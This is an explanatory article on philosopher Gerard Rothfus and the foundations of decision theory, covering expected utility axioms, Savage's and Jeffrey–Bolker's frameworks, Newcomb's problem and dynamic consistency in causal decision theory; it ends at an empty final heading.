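# Gerard Rothfus on the foundations of utility and preference

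## Who Gerard Rothfus is and the theory his work starts from

Gerard Rothfus is a philosopher who works on decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose given what one believes and wants. Most of his papers are about sequences of choices, in which someone makes a plan and later has to decide again whether to go through with it. Critics of causal decision theory, a leading rule for making choices, use such cases to argue that people who follow it will abandon their own best plans, and Rothfus has tried to answer them. He often works in a framework due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which he thinks discussions of such cases have neglected in favour of the one developed by the statistician Leonard Savage.

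### Career and authorship

Rothfus comes from Pittsburgh and took degrees in mathematics and philosophy at Pepperdine University in 2014. According to his *Academic CV*, he completed his doctorate in philosophy at the University of California, Irvine, in the summer of 2020, with a dissertation called "The Logic of Planning". Simon Huttegger chaired the committee, and Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett were members. That October he became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Konstanz in Germany, on Wolfgang Spohn's project on the foundations of decision and game theory. He joined UNC Chapel Hill as a teaching assistant professor on 1 August 2022, according to the UNC Philosophy Department, whose page still lists him although he has since left. He is now assistant professor of philosophy, politics and economics at Texas Christian University, according to TCU's *From Happiness to Democracy*.

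Rothfus has written few papers, and most of them are related. "Dynamic consistency in the logic of decision" appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2020. "Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice", written with Huttegger, followed in *Synthese* in 2021, and "A plan-based causal decision theory" in *Analysis* in 2022. "Evidence, causality, and sequential choice" appeared in *Theory and Decision* in 2024, six years after he first gave talks under that title. A paper on trolley problems came out in 2025. "Deference and Decision" is forthcoming. Its abstract uses "we" throughout, so Rothfus has at least one co-author, whom PhilPeople doesn't list.

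Credit is easier to misplace in AI researchers' online discussions, which refer to Rothfus indirectly. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, by Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein (2025), argues for Jeffrey's framework over Savage's. It appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems safe, and Rothfus is not an author. But in a December 2024 comment under Anna Salamon's *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Herrmann recommended "My writeup with Gerard about Jeffrey-Bolker", which compares the same two frameworks. He omitted the surname, but the subject fits Rothfus, and both men have taught at Chapel Hill. The write-up predates the February 2025 post, so the two are separate documents.

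PhilPeople lists no published version of the write-up among Rothfus's papers, and no known forum post has Rothfus in the byline. In January 2025 Herrmann posted "Deference and Decision-Making", whose title is very close to that of Rothfus's forthcoming paper, but this is weak evidence of shared authorship. The February post is by Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, though Herrmann may have worked out some of its ideas earlier with Rothfus.

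### Preference, probability and utility

In decision theory, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. On the standard view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), which has its critics, an agent's beliefs and desires determine what she chooses. Theorists model her beliefs with probabilities, numbers from 0 to 1 that represent how likely she thinks things are. They model her desires with a preference ordering, which ranks options from better to worse. They also give each possible result a number, called its utility, which is higher for better results. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

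Someone can be cautious about money and still maximise expected utility, because utility need not rise in proportion to money. If her utility is the square root of the dollars she gets, a sure $400 gives her a utility of 20. A coin toss between $1,000 and nothing pays $500 on average, but its expected utility is only about 15.8, half the square root of 1,000, so she takes the sure $400.

Why average, though? A bare ranking of results gives no reason to multiply anything by a probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied one in the 1940s. They considered preferences over lotteries, options that yield various results with stated probabilities, and imposed four axioms:

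- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when whatever happens otherwise is the same in both cases. Likewise for indifference.

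An example shows how these axioms lead to an average, the expected utility. Suppose someone prefers a concert to a film and a film to an evening at home. Give the concert utility 1 and the evening at home utility 0. By continuity, she ranks some lottery between the concert and home equal to the film. If that lottery gives a 70% chance of the concert, the film has utility 0.7. Now consider a coin toss between the film and home. Independence lets her replace the film with the lottery she ranks equal to it, which turns the coin toss into a 35% chance of the concert and a 65% chance of staying home. The coin toss's expected utility is also 0.35 (half of 0.7). She has to prefer a 40% chance of the concert, and home otherwise, to the coin toss.

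The same reduction works for every lottery. Each one is as good, by her lights, as some chance of the best result against the worst, and that chance is its expected utility. So there is a function *u* such that she ranks lottery *L* at least as high as lottery *M* exactly when

Σ *p*ᵢ *u*(*x*ᵢ) ≥ Σ *q*ᵢ *u*(*x*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the probabilities that *L* and *M* assign to result *x*ᵢ. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, as with the zero and the degree on a thermometer. Nothing else about *u* is.

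### What a representation theorem shows

A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described by probabilities and utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Savage instead started from preferences over acts alone and derived both a probability distribution over states of the world and a utility for each consequence, as Gaifman and Liu explain in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. The mathematician Ethan Bolker later proved a representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory.

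All these results show that the numbers exist if the preferences obey the axioms, but whether a rational agent must obey the axioms is disputed. One participant in the discussion under Salamon's post cites an example from the researcher Scott Garrabrant about a couple who want to be fair to each other. They might consider his choice of city and hers equally good, yet strictly prefer to toss a coin. Independence forbids that, because a mixture of two equally good options must be exactly as good as either. One can answer that the fairness of the toss is part of the outcome, so "her city after a fair toss" is different from "her city" and better. That saves the axiom, but with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

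The theorems also don't describe what goes on inside the agent. Someone whose preferences fit the axioms behaves *as if* she were multiplying probabilities by utilities, but she may never do the calculation. This bears on Salamon's question of whether any mind, human or artificial, would become a maximiser with one fixed utility function once it was clever enough. Salamon compares such theorems to physics problems that assume a frictionless plane, and doubts that they settle the matter. She seems right on this narrow point, since the theorems prove what follows from four axioms and don't predict which minds will come to satisfy them.

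A representation theorem also does not establish that preferences are more basic than beliefs and desires, though economists often assume they are. A commenter on the post by Herrmann and colleagues points out that one can derive probabilities from preferences, expected utilities from both, and preferences from expected utilities again. Each step is mathematically valid, but the mathematics does not determine which attitude explains which.

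### Frameworks, rules and Newcomb's problem

"Decision theory" can mean either a framework for modelling an agent's beliefs, desires and preferences, or a decision rule that tells the agent what to choose given those attitudes. Herrmann and colleagues are careful to separate the two. People often treat Jeffrey's framework and his rule as one, because he presented them together. His rule, evidential decision theory (EDT), says to choose the act whose truth would be the best news. But one can keep his framework and instead adopt causal decision theory (CDT), which says to choose the act expected to bring about the best results.

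The two rules usually agree. The standard case where they disagree is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, forecast what you would do. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

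| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility go by dollars, to keep the arithmetic easy. EDT weights each result by its probability *given the act*:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An evidential decision theorist takes one box, and at these stakes she would do so with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate.

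CDT weights the results by the unconditional probability that the million is there, since nothing you do now can put it in or take it out. If that probability is *q*, one box is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and both boxes are worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes the general point that the probabilities in the sum should depend on the act causally, not merely as evidence.

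If someone is sure she will take both boxes, she sets *q* at 0.01, and both rules assign that act a value of $11,000. The rules differ over the value of taking one box, which she is not going to do. EDT assigns it $990,000, because if she took one box, the million would very probably be there. CDT assigns it only $10,000, because the million is very probably missing and taking one box would not put it there.

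One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Causalists reply that the predictor had settled who would find a million before anyone chose, and that two-boxers got $1,000 more than they would have by taking only one box. I doubt either side has often persuaded the other this way, since each measures success differently. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe EDT as picking the act with the best distribution over outcomes and CDT as doing the same while holding fixed whatever is outside your control. They do not think one-boxing is enough to show that EDT is irrational.

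A better argument for taking both boxes imagines that you could look inside the opaque one first. Whatever you saw, you would then take both, whether you followed EDT or CDT, so the argument goes that you should take both now. Rothfus's forthcoming paper "Deference and Decision" generalizes this into the principle that if you know what a more informed version of yourself would do, you should already do the same. A second principle is that you should never use the value of events that your evidence rules out. The paper shows that no decision theory can satisfy both principles and still agree with EDT and CDT wherever those two agree.

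Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor shows the conflict clearly. Your evidence rules out taking both boxes and finding the million, or taking one and finding nothing. That leaves $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. This comparison favours taking one box, but the better-informed self still takes both.

Rothfus sided with CDT in the abstract of his dissertation, calling its prescriptions superior in Newcomb problems, but he went on to argue that the two rules recommend the same acts for fully rational agents.

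### Double effect

Causal structure also matters in his one published paper on ethics, "A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning", which appeared in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2025. The doctrine of double effect holds, roughly, that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The usual test cases are trolley problems. Diverting a runaway trolley on to a side track saves five people and kills one, and so does pushing a large man into its path, yet most people find the push much worse. If acts are judged only by their outcomes, it is hard to distinguish the two. The difference can be represented in a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on its direct causes. In such a model, the man's being hit lies on the path from the push to the rescue,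 whereas the death on the side track lies on a separate branch. Rothfus represents trolley problems as models of this kind, with some additions, to make precise both the complaint against consequentialism and one sort of deontological morality, on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

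## What preferences are about: Savage's framework and the Jeffrey–Bolker framework

Savage defined preferences over acts, while Jeffrey defined them over propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. This choice determines whether an agent can have beliefs about what she herself will do, and those beliefs matter a good deal when she makes plans.

### Savage's acts

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts with a set of states, which describe whatever is outside the agent's control, and a set of consequences, which are the things that can happen to her. An act is a function from states to consequences, so it specifies what she gets in each state.

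Suppose someone is deciding whether to go on a picnic. The states are rain and dry weather. The consequences are a sunny picnic, a rained-off picnic and an afternoon at home. An act assigns one of the three consequences to each of the two states, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 acts.

| | Dry: sunny picnic | Dry: rained-off picnic | Dry: home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rain: sunny picnic** | impossible | impossible | impossible |
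| **Rain: rained-off picnic** | go | impossible | go only if it rains |
| **Rain: home** | go only if it is dry | impossible | stay at home |

Five of the nine acts are impossible because they would require a sunny picnic in the rain or a rained-off picnic in dry weather. Two others are available only if she learns the weather before she decides. Savage still requires her to rank all nine. With ten states and ten consequences, she would have to rank ten billion acts.

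Savage used the impossible acts to infer what a person believes from what she prefers. Suppose she prefers a sunny picnic to an afternoon at home, and Savage wants to know whether she thinks rain or dry weather is more likely. He can offer her a sunny picnic if it rains and home otherwise, or a sunny picnic if it is dry and home otherwise. The prizes are the same, so if she prefers the second offer, she must think dry weather is more likely. The first offer is one of the five impossible acts, because it promises a sunny picnic in the rain.

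From rankings like these Savage derived both probabilities and utilities. His main axiom is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences in some of the states, her preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared consequences are. With his other axioms, this yields a unique probability *P* over states and a utility function *u*, with upper and lower limits, such that she ranks act *f* at least as high as act *g* exactly when

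Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)) ≥ Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(*g*(*s*)).

### Propositions instead of acts

In Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), "it rains", "I go on the picnic" and "I get wet" are all propositions, and the agent ranks them by how good it would be to learn that each was true. She can join propositions with "and" and "or" and negate them with "not", and a collection closed under these operations forms a Boolean algebra. Bolker's theorem requires the algebra to be complete, so that it contains the disjunction and conjunction of any collection of its propositions, even an infinite one. The algebra must also be atomless, which means that every proposition except the contradiction can be divided into more specific ones without end.

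Two quantities live on this algebra. The probability *P* is positive for everything except the contradiction. The other, *v*, is a signed measure: like a probability, it adds up over propositions that can't be true together, but it can be negative. One can think of *v*(*A*) as the amount that *A* contributes to the agent's overall expected utility. The desirability of *A* is then

*U*(*A*) = *v*(*A*) / *P*(*A*).

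Suppose *A* has probability 0.2 and desirability 10, while *B* has probability 0.3 and desirability 0, and they can't both be true. Then *v*(*A*) is 2 and *v*(*B*) is 0. "*A* or *B*" has *v* = 2 and probability 0.5, so its desirability is 2/0.5 = 4. Someone who learned only that one of the two was true would think *A* 40% likely, and 40% of 10 is 4.

The averaging axiom generalizes this without using numbers. If *A* and *B* are incompatible and the agent prefers *A* to *B*, then she ranks "*A* or *B*" strictly between them; if she is indifferent, she ranks it level with both. In *The Logic of Decision*, notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) described his theorem as a search for all the rankings that average in this way.

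Averaging alone doesn't give probabilities, so Bolker used a second axiom, impartiality. Suppose two incompatible propositions, *A* and *B*, both have desirability 10, and a third, *C*, is incompatible with both and has probability 0.3 and desirability 0. If *A* and *B* each have probability 0.2, "*A* or *C*" and "*B* or *C*" both have desirability 4. If *B* instead has probability 0.1, the desirability of "*B* or *C*" drops to 2.5. Comparing "*A* or *C*" with "*B* or *C*" therefore tests whether *A* and *B* are equally likely. Impartiality requires the result to be the same whichever *C* one uses, as long as *C* isn't exactly as desirable as *A* and *B*.

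It is hard to see why anyone would accept the impartiality axiom without already having probabilities in mind. Three decades after he proved the theorem, Bolker still listed "doing without impartiality" as a philosophical challenge.

### One ranking, several probabilities

Savage's theorem fixes the agent's probabilities uniquely, but Bolker's doesn't. Suppose *X* and not-*X* each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities 1 and −1, and every desirability in the algebra lies between those two values. Multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + 0.5*U*, where *U* is its desirability, and dividing its desirability by the same factor gives *X* probability 0.75 and desirability 2/3, and not-*X* probability 0.25 and desirability −2. The ranking of propositions is unchanged, because *U*/(1 + 0.5*U*) increases with *U*. The new probabilities are still additive, and the total is still 1. So this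 agent's preferences don't determine whether she thinks *X* is 50% or 75% likely.

An evidential decision theorist may not mind, since she chooses by the ranking and the ranking is the same, but causalists have a bigger problem. Suppose a coin has already landed, unseen. Betting on heads has desirability 1 if the coin shows heads and −1 if it shows tails, while declining has desirability 0 either way. The agent gives each combination of choice and coin a probability of 0.25, so betting and declining are equally good under both EDT and CDT. Rescaling as before changes the probability of betting with heads to 0.375 and of betting with tails to 0.125, while the other two combinations stay at 0.25. The options are still equally good under EDT. But the unconditional probability of heads is now 0.625, so the bet's value under CDT is 0.625 × 2/3 − 0.375 × 2, or about −0.33, and declining is better.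 A causalist who works in Jeffrey's framework therefore needs to know more about the agent than how she ranks propositions.

There are several ways to restore uniqueness. One is to assume that desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, since any rescaling factor of this kind then turns negative somewhere, which rules out rescaling. Another is to ask the agent directly which of two propositions she finds more likely and treat her answers as basic, alongside her preferences. The discussion under the post by Herrmann and colleagues mentions both remedies. Richard Bradley provided a third in the 1990s, when he proved that probabilities become unique if the agent also ranks conditionals such as "if it rains, I stay at home". Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, develops a general decision theory out of Jeffrey's, and Rothfus's paper with Huttegger is set within Bradley's treatment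 of conditionals.

### Richness and austerity

Herrmann and colleagues argue for preferring Jeffrey's framework on the basis of two demands. Richness requires a model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about herself. Austerity requires it to include only what she thinks is genuinely possible. They call a framework that meets both demands "subjectively naturalist" because it treats the agent as part of the physical world and describes that world as she sees it.

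They argue that Savage's framework fails on both counts. Its agent has probabilities for states but not for her own acts, so she can't have a degree of belief in "I go on the picnic". She must also rank every function from states to consequences, including acts she considers absurd, such as their example of controlling whether there is a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, her acts are propositions like any others, and she can leave the absurd ones out of the algebra.

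The authors present this as contributing to the study of embedded agency, the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by the AI safety researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to understand. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and complain that nearly all the best current theories of rational agency assume such an agent. Savage's framework clearly does so by separating acts from states. Herrmann and colleagues don't think that Jeffrey's framework solves the whole problem, and Herrmann himself thinks it needs something more to represent how an agent comes to see herself as in control of anything.

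Rothfus very likely helped with the comparison of the two frameworks, but there is no sign that he contributed the two demands or the link to naturalism. "Subjective naturalism" is Herrmann's term, according to a footnote in the post. In a comment under *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Herrmann recommended the earlier write-up with "Gerard" and gave two examples of how the frameworks differ. The first, that Savage requires agents to rank every function from states to consequences, is the austerity objection, though Herrmann didn't call it that. The second is that Savage's agents can't think their acts influence the state of the world.

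Demski had already made a different case for Jeffrey–Bolker in a forum essay against utility functions. He rejected the idea that an agent first assigns utilities to complete descriptions of the world and that the utility of everything else is an average over those. An agent inside the world can't hold such descriptions in her head, and she may also care about things she could never compute from them. If all she wants is for someone to press a button eventually, she can't conclude that she has failed from any finite stretch of history in which nobody has pressed it. On Jeffrey's approach, she can assign a desirability directly to "someone presses the button" and only has to keep it consistent with her other desirabilities.

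One critic replied that an embedded agent can keep her utility function if she defines it over the world in ordinary terms, such as buttons and people. When she learns physics, she works out how particles relate to the things she already cares about. This seems a good answer to the worry about complete descriptions, and it resembles Savage's own view that his axioms apply to "small worlds", such as the decision whether to break another egg into an omelette. But the small worlds have to be consistent with one another, and Jeffrey's framework has an advantage here because it requires the desirabilities of the finer possibilities within "a good omelette" to average out to the desirability of "a good omelette" itself, however the agent divides it.

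### Can Savage's framework be repaired?

A commenter on the 2025 post objects that Savage's framework can be as rich as anyone likes, because "state", "act" and "consequence" are only labels and nothing prevents a state from including facts about the agent. This works for many such facts, such as whether a dieter will give in to temptation next month, but it fails for the choice she is making now. If a state includes "I go on the picnic", the act of staying at home must still have a consequence in that state, because an act is a function on all the states. She would then have to rank an outcome in which she both stays at home and goes on the picnic. Broadening the terms to make the framework richer therefore makes the austerity problem worse.

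Gaifman and Liu instead address the impossible acts. To assign utilities, Savage assumed that for every consequence there is a constant act that produces it in every state, such as a sunny picnic whatever the weather. Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough, provided the agent isn't indifferent between them and utilities are needed only for acts with finitely many possible consequences. They also drop Savage's requirement that the collection of events be closed under infinite combinations.

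This repair helps a lot in the picnic example. Staying at home is already a constant act, and going to the office whatever the weather could be the second. If the agent starts with acts she could perform and builds others by following one act in the rain and another in the dry, none of them results in a sunny picnic in the rain. She still has to rank "go only if it is dry", which she may have no way of carrying out. So the repair meets most of the austerity objection, at least in simple cases, but it does not address the richness objection, because acts still have no probabilities.

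Another commenter suspects that Jeffrey–Bolker achieves its austerity by assuming a much more structured and theory-laden set of objects than a plain preference ordering. This is only half right, because both theorems start from a bare ranking and derive the numbers from it, and Savage's own axioms require infinitely many states. But a complete, atomless algebra is a strong assumption for a theory whose appeal is that it represents only what the agent has in mind, since nobody entertains endlessly finer propositions. Mongin and Baccelli (2021) raise a different objection in *Expected utility theory, Jeffrey’s decision theory, and the paradoxes*, arguing that the theory is too specific for the foundational role Bradley gives it.

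Another difficulty with Bolker's algebra also came up in the comments. Some things with probability zero seem possible, such as a physical constant having some exact value. In Bolker's algebra only the contradiction has probability zero, so the agent can believe that the constant lies in a range, however narrow, but can't even consider that it has a particular value. Physicists often consider such things. Austerity and richness conflict here, and the discussion in the thread doesn't resolve the conflict.

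One can avoid Bolker's axioms by giving up on deriving everything from preferences. A third commenter proposes to take probabilities as given and simply adopt the averaging formula as an axiom:

*U*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)*U*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*U*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)], for incompatible *A* and *B*.

If a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0, the formula also gives the desirability of a negation. In the earlier example, where *A* has probability 0.2 and desirability 10, not-*A* has desirability −2 / 0.8, or −2.5. This is much simpler, and it loses nothing for an agent who already has probabilities, but it doesn't help someone who, like Savage, wants to explain where the probabilities come from.

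### Probabilities for one's own acts

The richness demand assumes that an agent should have probabilities for her own acts. Spohn, on whose project Rothfus later worked in Konstanz, has denied this since the 1970s, at least for acts the agent is currently deliberating about. He considers it a merit of Savage's framework that it leaves these probabilities out.

A bet illustrates his worry. If someone choosing between tea and coffee doesn't much care which she drinks, she will pay nearly $10 for a bet that pays $10 if she chooses tea. She will then choose tea, however likely she had thought that was beforehand, so we can't infer her beliefs from the price she will pay. The probabilities also seem unnecessary for evaluating acts. In Jeffrey's formula, doubling an act's probability without changing what the act would be evidence for also doubles *v*, so its desirability stays the same.

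The betting argument shows only that bets are a bad way to measure people's beliefs about what they will choose. People do have such beliefs. Someone still deciding whether to go to a party can think she will probably go. These beliefs also affect the values CDT assigns to options. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is sure she will take both boxes should think it 1% likely that the million is there. If she instead thinks it 50% likely that she will take one box, she should think it 50% likely that the million is there, which raises the value CDT assigns to each option by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

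Spohn's side has a better argument when the agent is certain of what she will do. If she becomes sure that she won't take one box, "I take one box" has probability zero, its desirability is 0 divided by 0, and austerity removes it from the algebra. She can then no longer compare what she is doing with the alternative. Defenders of Jeffrey have to insist that a deliberating agent always keeps some doubt about what she will do. That is plausible for people, but it is an extra assumption that Savage doesn't need.

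A puzzle in the comments on the 2025 post bears on the same question. On each of seven days you wake up and choose one of two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and then your memory of the day is erased. On the first day the money is placed at random. On each later day it goes into the envelope you did not pick the day before. You can't randomize, so you will presumably make the same choice every day. If you think "today the money is in envelope 1" is 50% likely, you should expect to win $350 by always picking envelope 1. But with that strategy you can win only on the first day, so you should expect $50. If you instead decide that envelope 1 is unlikely to hold the money, you will pick envelope 2, and then the money will nearly always be in envelope 1. The commenter concludes that no probability is right and that the sentence, because it contains "today", doesn't express a proper proposition.

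Herrmann replied that "today" needs a precise meaning, which existing theories of belief about time can supply, and conceded that some such cases may have no stable answer. A more direct reply is that the $350 figure comes from treating the probability of "today the money is in envelope 1" as independent of the agent's choice. That probability can be 50% until she decides. But suppose she thinks it equally likely to be any of the seven days. *Given* that she picks envelope 1, the chance that it holds the money is 1/7 × 1/2, or 1/14, and the same goes for envelope 2. Each choice is therefore worth about $7.14 a day, or $50 over the week. Jeffrey's framework avoids this mistake because its algebra includes her choices. Whether the algebra should also include sentences about "today" is a separate dispute, which the two commenters didn't settle.

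### Austerity and what might have been

People learn from thinking about what they didn't do, but an austere model, which contains only what the agent thinks possible, seems unable to represent such thoughts. Someone who enters room A, finds nothing and learns that room B held $100 may regret not entering B. But she is certain that she didn't enter B, so the model leaves out the possibility that she did.

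A reply under the post by Herrmann and colleagues treats the regret as a lesson about the future. If she will face similar pairs of rooms again, "I should have entered B" is a useful way to note that rooms like B are worth trying. According to the reply, not every counterfactual can be handled like this. CDT is an awkward case because it evaluates an act by what it would bring about, even when the agent is nearly sure she won't perform it. In Jeffrey's framework, causalists usually use imaging, which moves the probability of each possible situation to the most similar one in which she performs the act. Some versions of imaging may bring back possibilities that a strict reading of austerity excludes.

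Another commenter raised a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the large box only if you would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million. An agent who ignores possibilities that her evidence rules out would take both boxes if she saw them full. The predictor foresees this, so it leaves the large box empty and she gets only $1,000. She might learn to choose differently in later rounds, as the commenter suggests, but that doesn't help someone who plays only once.

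Rothfus's forthcoming "Deference and Decision" comes close to this problem. Its abstract on PhilPeople describes a ban on using the value of events that your evidence rules out. So stated, the ban is very similar to austerity, but it applies to choices, while Herrmann and colleagues propose austerity as a condition on models. The paper describes a conflict between this ban and deference to a better-informed self, so anyone who extends austerity to choices faces that conflict too.

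## Causal and evidential decision theory when choices come in sequence

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has argued that CDT is dynamically inconsistent, because a causalist's later attitudes can stop her from carrying out the plan she judged best at the start. He takes this as a reason to prefer EDT. Much of Rothfus's work on CDT responds to that charge.

### A bet on the predictor

Jack Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* (2021) gives a version of one of Ahmed's cases with convenient numbers and calls it Ahmed's Insurance. It is Newcomb's problem with smaller sums and a bet at the end, and you know all the terms from the start. A transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if a reliable predictor forecast that you would take only that box, and a $50 debt if the predictor forecast that you would take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, you must bet on whether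 the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box only, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose you think the predictor is 90% accurate whatever you choose, and that the $50 and the debt are equally likely. CDT disregards what your choice indicates about the box, so it weights the two columns equally. The four plans are worth −$25, $25, −$15 and $35, and the best is to take both boxes and bet "wrong". But once you have taken both boxes, your choice is evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so you now think the debt is 90% likely. Betting "wrong" is now worth −$45 and betting "right" −$15. You therefore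 abandon the plan, bet "right" and lose $15 for certain, although taking the opaque box and betting "wrong" would have guaranteed you a $25 gain.

Knowing in advance that she will bet "right" doesn't help a causalist. It leaves her only two plans to compare, and she still prefers taking both boxes (−$15) to taking one (−$25). An evidential decision theorist weights the columns by how likely they are given her choice. She values taking only the opaque box and betting "right" at $55, more than any other plan, and she carries it out. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe another sequence of choices in which a causalist voluntarily loses money.

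### How causalists reply

Spencer rejects CDT for other reasons, but he sees nothing irrational in this loss. He treats the agent before and after the first choice as two players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if neither defects than if both do. The earlier self prefers taking both boxes whichever bet follows, and the later self prefers betting "right" whichever boxes she has. Both would rather have the sure $25 than the sure loss, but neither controls the other's choice.

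Another reply is to question the 50% probability. If you expect to take both boxes, you should think the debt is 90% likely. If you expect to take only the opaque box, you should think the $50 is 90% likely, and CDT then values that choice at $55 and taking both at −$15. So CDT favors whichever choice you expect to make. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* makes this point about a similar case of Ahmed's and argues that causalists should settle on the best of the stable options. In Ahmed's Insurance, that means taking the opaque box and betting "right", as EDT recommends.

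This avoids the loss, but it doesn't guarantee dynamic consistency. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* gives a counterexample with two buttons that you can press one after the other. A predictor has already predicted what you will do. If she predicted that you would press only the first button, you get $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. Otherwise, you get $10 for pressing both and nothing for anything else. At the start, pressing both is the only stable plan, because anyone who expected to press only the first would rather press neither. After the first press it is too late to press neither, so stopping there also becomes stable, and it is better than the original plan because it pays $12 instead of $10. A more permissive causalist, who accepts any stable option, can stick to the plan, but she may also accept the sure loss in Ahmed's Insurance.

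A case from J. Dmitri Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*, which he also set out in a comment under Schwarz's post, is difficult for both versions. You pick one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle. A predictor has foreseen which box you will end up with, and has left it empty, put $100 in the next box and put a bill for $100 in the one after. No sensible plan includes a swap, since you could have picked the other box for free. But suppose you have picked A, and *x* is your probability of keeping it. Keeping A is worth 100*x* − 100 dollars and swapping it is worth 100*x* − 60, so according to CDT you should swap whatever *x* is. You then have an empty box and have lost $60. Schwarz called the case worrying. Gallow thinks causalists can answer it with a better account of when one decision counts as part of a larger one.

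### Autonomy

In the third chapter of his dissertation, Rothfus tried to remove the source of the problem with a principle he calls Autonomy. It requires a rational agent to treat her acts as evidence for exactly what she thinks they cause. Taking both boxes doesn't put a debt in the opaque one, so she can't treat taking both as evidence of a debt.

In Ahmed's Insurance, someone who began by thinking the debt 50% likely must then think it 50% likely after taking both boxes. Betting "wrong" is still worth $35 and betting "right" −$15, so she carries out her plan. In Gallow's case, the chooser learns nothing new about the contents by picking or swapping a box, so if she picked the best box at the start, she has no reason to pay for another. Rothfus proved that Autonomy is enough to make causalists dynamically consistent. Building on Ahmed's work, he also gave a method for turning causalists'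 violations of Autonomy into inconsistencies.

Autonomy also removes the disagreement between CDT and EDT. Let *k* range over the hypotheses about how results depend on the agent's choice. The two theories value an act *a* as follows:

- EDT: Σ *P*(*k* | *a*) *U*(*a* and *k*)
- CDT: Σ *P*(*k*) *U*(*a* and *k*)

If choosing *a* gives no evidence about *k*, then *P*(*k* | *a*) equals *P*(*k*) and the sums are the same. Rothfus therefore equates the behaviour of fully rational causalists with maximising desirability, as EDT recommends. In Newcomb's problem such an agent takes both boxes whichever formula she uses, because she doesn't regard her choice as a sign of what the predictor did.

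But she may have excellent evidence that it is a sign. Suppose the predictor has been right about 990 of the last 1,000 people, including many careful decision theorists. Anyone who had seen this record would normally expect the predictor to be right about her too, but Autonomy implies that a fully rational agent would not. Schwarz calls the general idea that deliberating agents should treat their acts as independent of the past "implausible and unmotivated".

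The best argument Ahmed could find for the idea concerns a gambling addict deciding whether to gamble. Her past lapses are evidence that she will give in, but they are no reason to give in. If, for someone deliberating, "What will I do?" is the same question as "What should I do?", then her lapses shouldn't bear on either. Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express a prediction or an intention, and only the intention should be unaffected by her record. Schwarz adds that the two questions differ anyway for someone who doubts her own rationality.

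Causal modelling provides another defence of Autonomy. If an agent regards her choice as an intervention on the world from outside, a standard axiom called the Causal Markov Condition seems to make the choice independent of everything it doesn't affect. However, Stern (2024) points out in *The Chances of Choices* that the axiom doesn't guarantee this for agents with certain unusual kinds of evidence. Rothfus's recipe gives causalists a practical reason to want Autonomy to hold, but the prospect of losing $15 is not evidence that the predictor's record is misleading. Autonomy is very useful as a description of when CDT is safe, but it needs more support than the betting cases provide if it is to be a requirement on what to believe.

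### Two rooms

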